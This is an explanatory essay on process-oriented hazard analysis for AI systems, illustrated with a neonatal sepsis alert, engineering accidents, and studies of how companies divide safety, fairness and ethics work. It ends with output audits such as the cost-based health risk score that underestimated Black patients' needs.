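# Process-oriented hazard analysis for AI and the separation of safety, fairness and ethics teams

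## Hazards, harms and the difference between checking outputs and checking processes

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering in which analysts look for ways a system could do damage before anything has gone wrong. Engineers began using it on military equipment in the 1940s and later relied on it for spacecraft, airliners and nuclear plants. People who build artificial intelligence (AI) usually judge a model instead by its answers on data they held back from training. Checks for accuracy, unequal treatment of groups and dangerous responses mostly take this form, and different people often run each kind of check.

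Some researchers want to bring the older practice into AI. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) make the fullest proposal in *From Silos to Systems*. Their guideline, PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), is for analysing how people build, integrate and use an AI system. One of their three test cases, a hospital alert, is simple enough to illustrate the basic vocabulary.

### An alert for sepsis in preterm infants

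Late-onset sepsis is a severe infection that newborns pick up from their surroundings after the first week of life. Very premature infants are especially prone to it. The signs resemble those of other conditions, and laboratory tests tend to confirm the disease only once it has advanced, so doctors often start antibiotics on suspicion, even though the drugs have side effects. A Dutch team has built an algorithm that estimates the risk of sepsis from heart rate and oxygen saturation, which the hospital already records.

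*Development and clinical impact assessment of a machine-learning model* (van den Berg, Medina, Loohuis and colleagues, 2023) compared 292 infants who had sepsis with 1,497 matched controls, all admitted between 2008 and 2019. At the moment of clinical suspicion, the algorithm reached an AUC of 0.73, meaning that a randomly chosen infant with sepsis had a 73% chance of getting a higher risk score than a randomly chosen infant without it. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers then simulated hourly predictions over the infants' whole hospital stays. With alarms capped at three a day, the algorithm flagged at least 47% of the infants with sepsis before doctors suspected it.

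Those figures come from an output audit, which judges a model or product by what it produces. A fairness audit of this kind would compute them separately for different groups, for example girls and boys, or infants of different ethnic origin. Benchmarks are also output audits, as is red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

If a ward switches the alert on, up to 53% of septic infants will get no alarm before a doctor would have noticed something unaided. This does no harm as long as doctors watch as closely as they did before. But a doctor who takes the lack of an alarm to mean that an infant is well may watch less closely and order the blood test later than she would have without the alert, a delay that the study's AUC of 0.73 does not measure.

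Rismani and colleagues make the same point in general terms: an accuracy or fairness audit of the model alone could have acceptable results, yet an infant could still die because a clinician overtrusted or misread the alert. They did not test this argument. During their analysis the alert was running in "shadow mode", producing predictions that clinicians did not use, so nobody could have observed overtrust. An AUC of 0.73 is also middling, and a careful auditor would have advised caution for that reason alone. Van den Berg and colleagues did consider the ward, capping alarms at three a day because they expected staff to tire of more. But a replay of old records cannot show how doctors would change their behaviour in response to the alert.

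### Losses, hazards and the line around the system

A loss is damage to something that a stakeholder values. PHASE takes the idea from STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), an established method of hazard analysis. The STPA handbook by Leveson and Thomas (2018), the engineers who developed the method, counts as losses death, injury, property damage, a failed mission, a damaged reputation, leaked information and anything else that stakeholders find unacceptable. For the sepsis alert, the PHASE analysis lists loss of the infant's life or health, time, the credibility of the physicians and the hospital, patient privacy, and quality. Writers on AI ethics usually say "harm" where safety engineers say "loss". PHASE depends on the definition being broad enough to include unfair treatment as well as death.

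A hazard comes before the harm. Leveson and Thomas define it as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of environmental conditions. In their example of a nuclear plant, engineers cannot control the wind, and perhaps cannot control where the nearest city is, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. On the neonatal ward, the hazard is a septic infant going untreated, a delay that only some infants would survive.

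Analysts easily confuse hazards with their causes. The handbook warns against listing "operator is distracted" or "brake failure" as a hazard, because an analyst who starts with one cause tends to overlook the others. One of the hazards in the PHASE case, that the physician misunderstands the algorithm's output, therefore looks more like a cause. Another, that the physician diagnoses sepsis too late, is closer to a hazard. Overtrust and a faulty heart-rate sensor are then both possible causes of a late diagnosis.

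The hazards an analysis can find depend on its system boundary, which encloses the part of the system that the analysis covers and that the system's designers can influence. Rismani and colleagues draw three boundaries for the sepsis alert. The first encloses data collection and processing, where they find hazards such as a training set that breaks privacy rules. The second encloses model development and evaluation, where one hazard is a model that nobody can interpret. Late diagnosis appears only within the third, which encloses clinical use. An output audit also has a boundary, even if nobody specifies it. For the AUC of 0.73, that boundary includes the model but not the doctor.

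A process-oriented hazard analysis is a search for hazards in the decisions, handovers and feedback through which people develop, integrate and use an AI system. For the sepsis alert, the analyst would ask who chose the training data and whether they consulted doctors, what a doctor can learn from an alarm, and how the developers would find out if doctors began to ignore alarms. PHASE arranges such questions in four steps, from listing losses to explaining how unsafe decisions come about.

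### Hazard analysis and compliance checking

"Checking the process" also has a more familiar meaning, a compliance check, in which an inspector asks whether a company has a procedure and whether staff followed it. A company can fully pass this check while a hazard remains.

Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, describes the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. At annual inspections, regulators confirmed that the company had the right documented procedures and made a few spot checks on whether staff used them. Everyone concerned believed that ethylbenzene, the liquid operators used to warm up the reactors, could not react with the catalyst inside. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition changed over the years and nobody repeated them. The start-up instructions were also incomplete and partly wrong, so following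 them more faithfully would not have removed the danger. A hazard analyst would have asked what had to remain true for the procedure to be safe, and who would notice if it stopped being true.

Stricter compliance checking might still have helped at Moerdijk. Shell had not properly followed its own rules for managing changes, and according to Leveson, the regulators let some conduct pass that they could have called violations. But an inspector needs a sound procedure to check against, and someone has to look for the hazards before writing one. A hospital could document that every physician had completed a course on the sepsis alert and still not know whether the physicians trusted the alert too much.

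### What the different teams examine

Companies that develop AI tend to divide these checks among people with different training. Fairness specialists typically search datasets and models for bias and for gaps in performance between groups. Ethics staff work more with qualitative frameworks and impact assessments, and examine the social and legal consequences in a particular setting. Safety teams test how a model behaves under hostile or unexpected conditions, and at some companies "safety" also covers catastrophic risks from very capable systems.

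Companies divide safety, fairness and ethics work differently. What one company treats as a fairness issue may go to an ethics review at another, or to whoever runs the product. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people at six companies whose jobs included work on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Their job titles included ethics reviewer, policy advisor, user researcher, product manager and software engineer.

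For the sepsis alert, a fairness specialist might compare missed cases between groups of infants, an ethics reviewer might ask about parents' consent, and a safety engineer might feed the algorithm corrupted sensor data. Any of them, or none, could be responsible for considering the doctor who relaxes because the alert is silent. User researchers study how far people rely on an AI assistant. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon acknowledge this work but object that it looks at single interactions without connecting them to the rest of the system. A fair test of PHASE would compare it with a good reliance study, not just a table of accuracy figures, because such a study might catch the overtrusting doctor without any hazard analysis.

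### From failed parts to unsafe interactions

The first methods of hazard analysis were designed to find parts that could break. Two methods from the 1940s to the 1960s are still widely used. Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) lists how each component or step can fail and ranks the failures. Fault tree analysis starts from an accident and works backwards to the failures that could combine to produce it. Both treat an accident as a chain of events. For example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts under pressure, and fragments injure someone. Engineers can break the chain at any link, with a coating, thicker metal or a protective wall.

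Leveson and Thomas explain that this way of working assumes that components behave the same in isolation as they do together, and that no feedback loops run between them. These assumptions held well enough for electromechanical equipment but fit software and people badly. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Leveson therefore distinguishes accidents in which components fail from what the sociologist Charles Perrow called system accidents, which arise from interactions among components that may all be working as specified.

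One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that had to shut off its descent engines as soon as it touched the ground. Sensors on its legs detected touchdown, but they also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This was normal for such sensors, but the software requirements did not mention it. The software engineers had decided to start the landing program early to even out the load on the processor. Although the sensors, engines and software each did what their designers had specified, the program registered the false signals as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

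The crash of a Tupolev airliner landing in Moscow in 2012 is a closer parallel to the sepsis ward. To prevent pilots from reversing thrust in mid-air, the software blocked the thrust reversers until switches registered weight on the wheels. Because the touchdown was soft and there was a crosswind, the switches did not activate. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and called for high engine power to stop sooner. Instead, the aircraft accelerated forwards and hit a highway embankment. To foresee this accident, an analyst would have had to consider the switches, the software and the pilots' expectations together.

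A sceptic can reply that the requirements failed. Leveson would agree, since she places the error in the design of the system as a whole. She argues that testing parts against their specifications won't reveal this error, because the parts pass. With machine learning, the distinction between component failure and normal operation is less clear. An algorithm that misses some septic infants is making errors, yet it performs exactly as its developers measured and reported. Whether a missed infant counts as a component failure depends on what the hospital thought it was installing.

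In the early 2000s, Leveson proposed STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) to replace the chain of events. It has become the foundation of system safety, the branch of safety engineering that treats safety as a property of the whole system, including people and organisations. In STAMP, an accident happens because nothing kept the system within safe limits. A controller, which can be a person, a program or an organisation, acts on a process and gets feedback from it. The controller chooses its actions using a model of the process's current state. When feedback is missing, late or misleading, the model becomes inaccurate, and an action that seems reasonable becomes dangerous. The doctor on the ward is a controller, her understanding of the infant's condition is her model, and the alert is part of her feedback. If no alert comes for a sick infant and she takes that to mean the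 infant is well, her model is wrong.

STAMP also treats managers and regulators as controllers, so an analyst can include causes such as the years of cost-cutting at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, where the company had shut off refrigeration and put off maintenance long before the 1984 leak. It still counts component failures as one kind of cause among several. But STAMP is a set of assumptions about how accidents happen, and its plausibility does not show that analysts who adopt it will find more hazards in an AI product.

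### Two claims to test

The case for process-oriented hazard analysis of AI rests on the claims that analysing the process finds hazards that output audits miss and that it brings divided teams together. Either could be true without the other. In the PHASE cases, the lead author carried out each analysis after talking to developers and other experts, and no company's safety and fairness teams had to cooperate for her to find a hazard. Staff from every team could also work on a shared diagram for a month and get on better afterwards, yet discover nothing the audits had missed. The PHASE paper uses "silos" in its title mainly to refer to checks that examine a dataset, a model or an interaction without its connections, rather than to divided teams.

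A longer list is poor evidence for the claim about hazards, because an analyst can always add entries. Supporting the claim would take a hazard that proved real in a system that competent auditors had examined and passed. Leveson and Thomas write that STPA has found everything that older methods found, and more, in every comparison made. But they are judging their own method, and the comparisons were with FMEA, fault trees and similar methods, not with audits of AI outputs. In 2026 Leveson was more reserved, saying that there were very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP, the standard method in the chemical industry.

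Testing the claim about teams requires observing organisations at work. Leveson reports that companies have found it easier to get software engineers, hardware engineers and human-factors experts to communicate once they share one model of the system, but she cites no study. One reason to expect this is that specialists who investigate separately can each stop at the explanation from their own field. In 1995 an American Airlines jet turned towards mountains near Cali, in Colombia, after a pilot typed "R" instead of "ROZO" into the navigation computer. Leveson's 2004 paper lists seven explanations for what happened, among them a skipped cross-check by the crew, charts that did not match the computer's database, gaps in the airline's training and the lack of an international standard. Each is sufficient on its own, and she suspects that the choice among them may reveal more about the person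 choosing than about the crash.

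## Why safety, fairness and ethics work is divided: publication records, company records and interviews

Dividing work among specialists is ordinary practice. Hospitals, for example, have separate departments for cardiology and anaesthesia. The division becomes a problem when one team's findings, methods or authority do not reach another team that needs them. The first team is then a silo. For example, a user researcher may do good work and learn that doctors relax when the sepsis alert stays silent, but she works in a silo if the engineers who set the alarm threshold never hear about it.

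Separate job titles are weak evidence of silos. Researchers have looked for separation in co-author lists and conference papers, and have interviewed company staff about its causes. The companies' own reorganisations are a third, less precise source of evidence.

### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship across the two fields. From 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, they kept the 6,442 that matched at least one of 216 safety or ethics keywords and that a language model also judged relevant. They labeled a paper safety if it matched only safety keywords, ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and mixed if it matched both (9.5% of papers). They labeled authors based on their papers. Among the 4,564 authors with two or more papers, 83.1% of collaborations were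 within one field.

That figure probably overstates the gap. Two people who write a paper together share its keywords, so each joint paper makes their labels more similar, and the method itself produces some of the agreement. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks in which they had shuffled the labels at random, but shuffling removes this effect from those networks, so the comparison cannot correct for it. There is also a large middle group, as 51% of authors with two or more papers had a mixed record.

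The claim that a few people hold the fields together is weaker still. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety authors and ethics authors, but the figure was 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network. The figures for reach are more persuasive and show a real but modest separation. Within five co-authorship steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5% with shuffled labels.

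How wide the gap looks also depends on how a study defines safety. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. They reserved "safety" for work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and put robustness and explanation for ordinary models in a separate class. Their labels closely matched those in *Mind the Gap!* on which papers were ethics, but their safety class was narrower because Roytburg and Miller also count robustness and explainability as safety.

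Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue for the opposite choice. They reviewed 383 papers from searches up to November 2023 and concluded that most safety research continues ordinary engineering and need not revolve around human extinction. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy data and outliers, but the search terms, which were variants of "safe", "robust" and "align", favoured papers on robustness. They did not search for fairness or ethics, and their questions concerned risks and remedies, so the review cannot show whether the two communities work together.

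According to Silva and Oduro's data, safety and ethics researchers go to some of the same conferences. General machine learning and language conferences published 97.1% of the safety papers and 65.8% of the ethics papers. The fields differ more in the evidence they use than in where they publish.

| Evidence used | Safety papers (2,182) | Ethics papers (4,226) |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
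| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

A doctor's misplaced trust in an alert would show up in data from participants or from a deployed system. Safety researchers almost never use either. Ethics researchers use them more often, but fewer than one ethics paper in 20 draws on a deployed system. These findings come from coding abstracts, which can omit a small user study. Even so, merging the two literatures would yield little knowledge about systems in use, because neither field has collected much data on them.

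Research on toxicity filters shows how separating safety and ethics work might do damage. Developers use these filters to stop models from producing abusive language, and several papers found that the filters harm speakers of African American English. Silva and Oduro, who argue that AI safety neglects harm to Black people, point out that researchers framed these findings as ethics even though a safety measure had caused the harm. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described racial harm in safety terms. This is the strongest example in the publication record of ethics research producing a finding that safety work needs, but it doesn't show that the finding failed to reach filter developers. Some of the papers appeared at AAAI and NAACL, large conferences where people who build filters also publish, and a developer can read a paper however it was classified.

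Co-authorship is also a poor measure of contact within a company, because colleagues may talk every day without publishing together, and co-authors may work for different employers.

### Teams formed, merged and dissolved

Press reports and statements to staff give a partial history of the teams. At Microsoft, the Office of Responsible AI wrote company rules, and a separate Ethics and Society team helped designers and engineers apply them. In March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off the rest of the Ethics and Society team during a round of 10,000 job cuts. The team had already shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to about seven. Microsoft said it had meanwhile added responsible AI staff in the Office and in its product teams.

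In 2021, after a public dispute over the departure of Timnit Gebru, a co-leader of its Ethical AI team, Google gathered its responsible AI research under one vice-president. Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team, which examined new products for possible harms, in September 2022. In November 2023 it broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to the group that built generative AI products, saying this would bring them closer to the development of its core products. Google gave a similar reason in April 2024, when its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved the responsible AI teams in its research division into Google DeepMind, which builds its models.

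OpenAI's reorganisations affected teams that worked on very capable future systems. In July 2023 it announced a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders resigned, and said it was integrating the work into its wider research. Jan Leike, one of the leaders, said that safety had taken second place to products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. In October 2024 OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for human-level AI. In February 2026 it disbanded its Mission Alignment team and called this routine reorganisation.

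Meta, Google and OpenAI all said they were moving specialists closer to developers. If they did, the moves should have reduced the separation between teams. They may also have left the specialists with less power to object, since a fairness researcher who joins a product group usually reports to someone who has to meet a launch date. Outsiders cannot tell which effect was larger. The public record also overrepresents closures, because news outlets report the closing of a team but not the hiring of a dozen specialists into a product group.

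The companies' published safety frameworks are better evidence of how much authority teams have. Silva and Oduro note that the frameworks of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, concentrate on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most contain no threshold at which unequal treatment of groups would force the company to act. NVIDIA's framework is an exception because it requires an ethics committee to review unlawful discrimination at scale. At a company without such a rule, a fairness team could promptly report a severe disparity to the right people and the framework would not require any action, though other company policies might.

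### What practitioners report

Most of what outsiders know about daily work in these companies comes from asking employees. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of responsible AI work, which covers fairness, transparency, privacy, accountability and related harms. Its search covered studies up to August 2025. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 participants, and 28 used surveys. Only three observed practitioners in their workplace through contextual inquiry, and two ran controlled experiments.

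The evidence is therefore broad, but it consists mostly of people's accounts of their own jobs. Those accounts are valuable on matters that employees experience directly, such as deadlines. They are less reliable on why a manager ignored a report, which an employee may have to guess. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies of the type they were reviewing, so they had expert knowledge of the literature and some stake in it.

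Deng and colleagues found clear improvements. In the earlier studies, many practitioners said they did no fairness testing, or did it only after a public embarrassment. From 2023 onwards, more of them described regular in-house tests, dedicated jobs and oversight committees with members from several departments. Engineers who had never heard of fairness toolkits in the early studies were adapting them to their own products in the later ones. Some companies had also begun to record user-reported failures in internal databases.

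Part of this trend could come from researchers interviewing different people in different years. In one of the reviewed studies, Vaast (2025) avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They too described a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. Interviews cannot show whether their companies' products had become any less harmful.

The complaints are just as consistent. More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies often give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. More than 100 report that guidelines, tools and policies are too abstract to apply to a particular product. These counts measure how often researchers hear a complaint, not how many companies have the problem. The papers also cover a narrow part of the world, and only nine included participants from Asia. The review gives conflicting figures for the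 United States, 130 of 161 papers in one place and 38% in another.

The review also contains little about frontier developers. Most of the studies concern predictive systems, such as models that score loan applications. Deng and colleagues recommend that researchers study OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind next. A finding about a bank's fairness team may or may not apply to a laboratory that releases a new general-purpose model every few months.

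### How information gets lost

Understaffing is the most common complaint about resources. Companies assign software engineers and data scientists to the core model first, and the responsible AI team gets whoever is left. Practitioners also told researchers that they had to evaluate fairness or privacy within the schedules and budgets of model developers or product teams, so they checked for bias superficially when they could have done a deeper analysis.

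Such a schedule excludes questions that take a long time to answer. With two weeks and the hospital's old records, a team could compare the sepsis alert's accuracy for girls and boys, but finding out whether doctors rely on the absence of an alert would take months on a ward. The manager who approves the launch then sees the quick result and can easily mistake it for the whole assessment. Tight schedules also exclude outside experts. In two of the reviewed studies, by Hine and Barnaghi (2024) and Hopkins and colleagues (2025), teams wanted domain experts to help evaluate their models but could not involve them because timelines did not match and money was short. Companies that consult users tend to do so after settling the core features, when a nurse's objection might still change the training leaflet but is unlikely to change the design.

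People in other professions can also misunderstand a finished result. Deng and colleagues report that data scientists and engineers often have no training in explaining a fairness audit to designers, business managers or compliance staff, and that people with backgrounds in law, ethics or design struggle to turn a policy into something an engineer can build. For example, a compliance officer might read that the sepsis alert satisfies "equal opportunity" without knowing what the term leaves out. In fairness research, it means that the algorithm catches the same share of truly sick infants in each group. It does not cover false alarms, so one group could still receive far more needless antibiotics.

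Technical staff make such mistakes too. Balayn and colleagues (2023), also among the reviewed studies, found that many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding which ones suited their case, then used the ones they had picked to defend the model.

Differences in vocabulary may hide interests that the research fields share. Roytburg and Miller point out that ethics researchers study "transparency" and safety researchers "interpretability", and that both are trying to understand opaque models. They also pair "accountability" with "scalable oversight". The first pairing is convincing, but the second is less so, because accountability concerns who answers for a harm, while scalable oversight concerns how people can supervise a system whose work they can no longer check unaided. Translating between the fields would help in some places, but in others they are working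 on different problems.

Ownership is a separate difficulty, since a person may understand a problem but have nobody to give it to. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations in late 2019 for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*. More than half worked on responsible AI alone, and 11 of the 26 did responsible AI work as volunteers on top of their official jobs. One described running into the question "Whose job is this?" when the subject was new to the organisation. Another, a data scientist, had noticed ethical concerns but found it hard to communicate between the managers and the responsible AI team, and more senior people made the decisions.

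In these organisations, people raised warnings through personal relationships. One interviewee collected screenshots of bad algorithmic results and passed them to influential colleagues. Someone with fewer contacts might have seen the same results and had no effect. This channel is also lost when the person leaves, and some interviewees had left their organisations by October 2020.

Rakova and colleagues found their interviewees through personal recommendations, and 21 of the 26 were in the United States. Companies have created many formal roles since 2019, so the share of people doing this work as volunteers is probably lower now. At least one responsibility remains unclear, since recent studies in the 161-paper review still describe confusion over who should keep responsible AI documentation up to date.

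Software engineers have to build very large systems from modules. Each module has an interface, which other people need to know to use it, and an implementation, which they can ignore. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers and found that this modularity also shaped what they felt responsible for. The engineers often thought that the questions in ethics guidelines were for someone earlier or later in the supply chain.

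In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder and Nafus explain that an engineer in the middle of the chain does not know what biases the dataset had when it arrived, or who will use the finished product and for what. This makes it hard for her to feel responsible for either. For the sepsis alert, the people who trained the algorithm might assume that the hospital will teach its doctors about missed cases, while the hospital assumes that the developers have designed for them. Neither side has been careless by its own standards. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the outcome as a "nobody's fault" environment, where each participant can plausibly blame another.

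Other papers repeat the argument, including *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) and *No One to Blame* (2026). Both cite Widder and Nafus for it, so they do not confirm it independently. Widder and Nafus's 27 interviews show that some engineers reason this way, but the sample is too small to show how many do.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why an organisation that uses AI may be unaware of a risk its suppliers built in. A supplier may know of the risk and not disclose it, probably for commercial reasons. It may not know that it has created one. Or the risk may come only from the way different suppliers' technologies interact. Better communication would help when a supplier keeps quiet, but not when nobody has noticed an interaction, because nobody has the information to pass on. Someone has to look for such an interaction, like the one between the sensors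 and software of the Mars Polar Lander. Of all the causes of silos, this is the strongest reason to use a process-oriented hazard analysis rather than hold more meetings.

Incentives also affect which of the available facts people want. Practitioners told Rakova and colleagues that they had to fit their work to product teams' metrics, which count clicks, new users and lost customers. A delayed launch affects these metrics within weeks, but a harm prevented by the delay never appears in them. The person deciding whether to launch therefore has a precise estimate of the losses from a delay but almost no estimate of the harm it would prevent. Volunteers also could not work out how to present what they had done in their performance reviews. Some interviewees tried to supply the missing estimate by arguing that fixing a problem before launch is much cheaper than fixing it afterwards.

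Incentives can also encourage this work. Deng and colleagues cite recent studies in which some practitioners had good documentation among their performance targets and kept it up although it was laborious. Practitioners ranked privacy first in all four surveys in the review that asked them to rank their concerns, which the reviewers connect to privacy law. Lawyers already had the authority to stop a product over privacy, so privacy findings could plausibly reach someone able to act on them. Nobody has tested whether privacy findings get further inside companies than fairness findings.

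### Weak teams and isolated teams

Most of this evidence describes responsible AI teams with too few people, too little time and too little influence. Such a team can still be well connected to other teams. Its members might attend every product meeting and explain their findings clearly, yet be overruled every time. A powerful team can also be isolated, as when a security group blocks a release without telling the fairness group why.

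The evidence for weakness is about as strong as interviews can provide, with more than 120 papers covering several years and many kinds of company. There is very little evidence that safety and fairness teams in the same company are isolated from each other. The four main challenges in the 161-study review are lack of knowledge, lack of organisational support, poorly tailored tools and barriers to working with outsiders. The communication failures it describes are mostly between technical and non-technical roles. A few of the recent studies report that teams in one organisation cannot see each other's work on generative AI, but the review does not single out safety and fairness teams.

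The other sources do not provide this evidence either. Rakova and colleagues recruited people in responsible AI and fairness work, and the 30 practitioners whom Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed worked on social and ethical risks. Neither study was designed to include safety researchers, the other side of the supposed divide. *Mind the Gap!* covers both sides, but only through their conference papers. None of these studies tested the divide directly by following a sample of findings through a company. Such a test could take 50 results from fairness tests and record which other teams heard of each one, when, and what they changed.

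PHASE might help isolated teams, since a shared analysis would put the fairness specialist's and the safety engineer's findings on the same diagram. For a team that is weak but not isolated, it could add another unpaid task without extending the deadline. The interviews suggest that weakness is more common than isolation, though researchers have also looked much harder for weakness.

### The case for specialised teams

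Some of this work is too difficult to assign to non-specialists. Differential privacy, for instance, adds carefully measured noise to data or results so that outsiders learn very little about any one person. Sarathy and colleagues (2023), whose study is part of the review, found that practitioners often lacked a basic understanding of it. More than 120 of the reviewed papers report that even people with responsible AI duties lack the expertise to carry them out well. A company would probably make this worse if it dissolved its specialist teams and asked every engineer to attend to safety, fairness and ethics.

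Staff at start-ups recognise that they should test for bias and explain their models, but the pressure to survive makes this difficult, and they struggle more than large companies with dedicated teams. Start-ups also have less money, so the lack of a dedicated team is only one possible reason. The improvement since 2023 is also consistent with dedicated staff helping, since regular fairness testing spread while companies were creating specialised jobs.

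Keeping reviewers separate from the product group also has advantages. Rakova and colleagues presented their early findings at a conference workshop, where participants discussed them in 13 groups. Several groups wanted people at different levels, including an internal oversight committee, to have the power to veto an AI system. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the launch would find it hard to use that power. Moving her into the product team would give her better information, but it would also give her a stronger reason not to object.

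Specialists therefore need a dependable way to pass on what they learn, and sometimes one person provides it. In a study by Wang and colleagues (2023), user experience practitioners watched how people dealt with large language models and turned what they saw into changes that engineers could make. They could do this because they understood the users and the engineers listened to them. On the sepsis ward, a nurse who attends the developers' meetings could play the same role, provided that the developers hold a meeting before they set the alarm threshold.

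## What output audits find and where they stop

Much of what these specialists can pass on comes from output audits. Deng and colleagues say that current responsible AI tools focus mainly on model outputs. This focus has practical advantages. An auditor can often test a model without knowing how the company built it, another auditor can repeat the test, and a manager can compare results from month to month.

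### From a test set to a verdict

To audit the sepsis alert for fairness, an auditor would choose which infants to include, such as everyone admitted to the ward in one year. She would pick a measure, such as the share of septic infants that the alert catches, and set the risk score at which the alarm sounds. She would then compute the measure for each group and decide how large a gap between groups is acceptable. Researchers call this disaggregated evaluation.

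Whether an audit finds a gap between groups can depend on the measure it uses. Suppose the alert catches 80% of septic infants and gives a false alarm for 10% of the others, in each of two groups of 1,000. In the first group 200 infants have sepsis, so there are 160 correct alarms and 80 false ones. In the second group only 100 have sepsis, so there are 80 correct alarms and 90 false ones. An auditor who compares the share of septic infants the alert misses finds no gap, while one who compares the share of alarms that are correct finds 67% in the first group and 47% in the second.

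*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) recounts a dispute of this kind over COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend after release. The news organisation ProPublica showed that the score's error rates differed by race. Northpointe, which made the score, answered that it was calibrated, meaning that people with the same score were equally likely to reoffend whatever their race. Both claims could be true, and mathematicians and economists have since proved that no score can be calibrated and also have equal error rates across races, except in special cases such as a score that makes no errors.

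A gap between groups does not always point to a fault, either. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even ideal predictors, which extract everything the data can reveal about the outcome, generally perform differently across groups. If one group has more borderline cases, for example, the best possible predictor will make more mistakes on it. Pfohl and colleagues advise auditors to write down their assumptions about how the data arose and to adjust the comparison for such differences.

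A benchmark uses a fixed set of tasks or prompts instead of a population, and a scoring rule such as the share of answers that match a key. Because everyone can run the same set, companies can compare models and track progress over time. But results can vary considerably with how testers prompt the model, as Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) note in *Organization Matters*, an interview study of red teaming.

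Red teamers try an attack, watch how the system responds and adapt the next attempt, rather than working through a fixed set of tests. This lets them find failures that nobody had listed in advance. Their results are weak evidence of how often ordinary users will meet those failures, because ordinary users are not trying to cause them.

### The health risk score that predicted cost

One of the best-known successes of an output audit dates from 2019. American hospitals were using a commercial risk score to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The algorithm's maker had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs in the coming year, assuming that patients with higher costs are sicker. The algorithm did not use race as an input.

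*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) uses the algorithm's scores and the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

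The researchers asked whether patients with the same score were equally sick. If R is the risk score and H is a measure of health, the condition is E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White], where E is the average. They first used the number of active chronic conditions as H. At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions and White patients had 3.8. Blood pressure, blood sugar and other laboratory results showed the same pattern.

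A simulation of the effect on enrolment replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then ran the same test with cost in place of health, and the algorithm passed. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. The two results are consistent because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients received less care for their illnesses, so the algorithm underestimated their needs even though it predicted their costs accurately.

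The researchers tested whether the choice of target was the cause by training three new algorithms that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the patients each algorithm placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| What the algorithm predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
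| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. The auditors had traced the disparity in the algorithm's outputs to a decision developers made before training, which was to predict cost. They could do this because they measured the outcome that mattered to patients, and the hospital had recorded that outcome separately from cost. They also had unusual access to information about the algorithm. Scores and health records were enough to reveal the disparity, but to explain it the auditors needed to know what the algorithm predicted, which outside auditors often cannot find out.

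After Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's maker, it repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients nationwide. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. This largely resolves the concern that the original result came from an unusual hospital. A new target that combined health and cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

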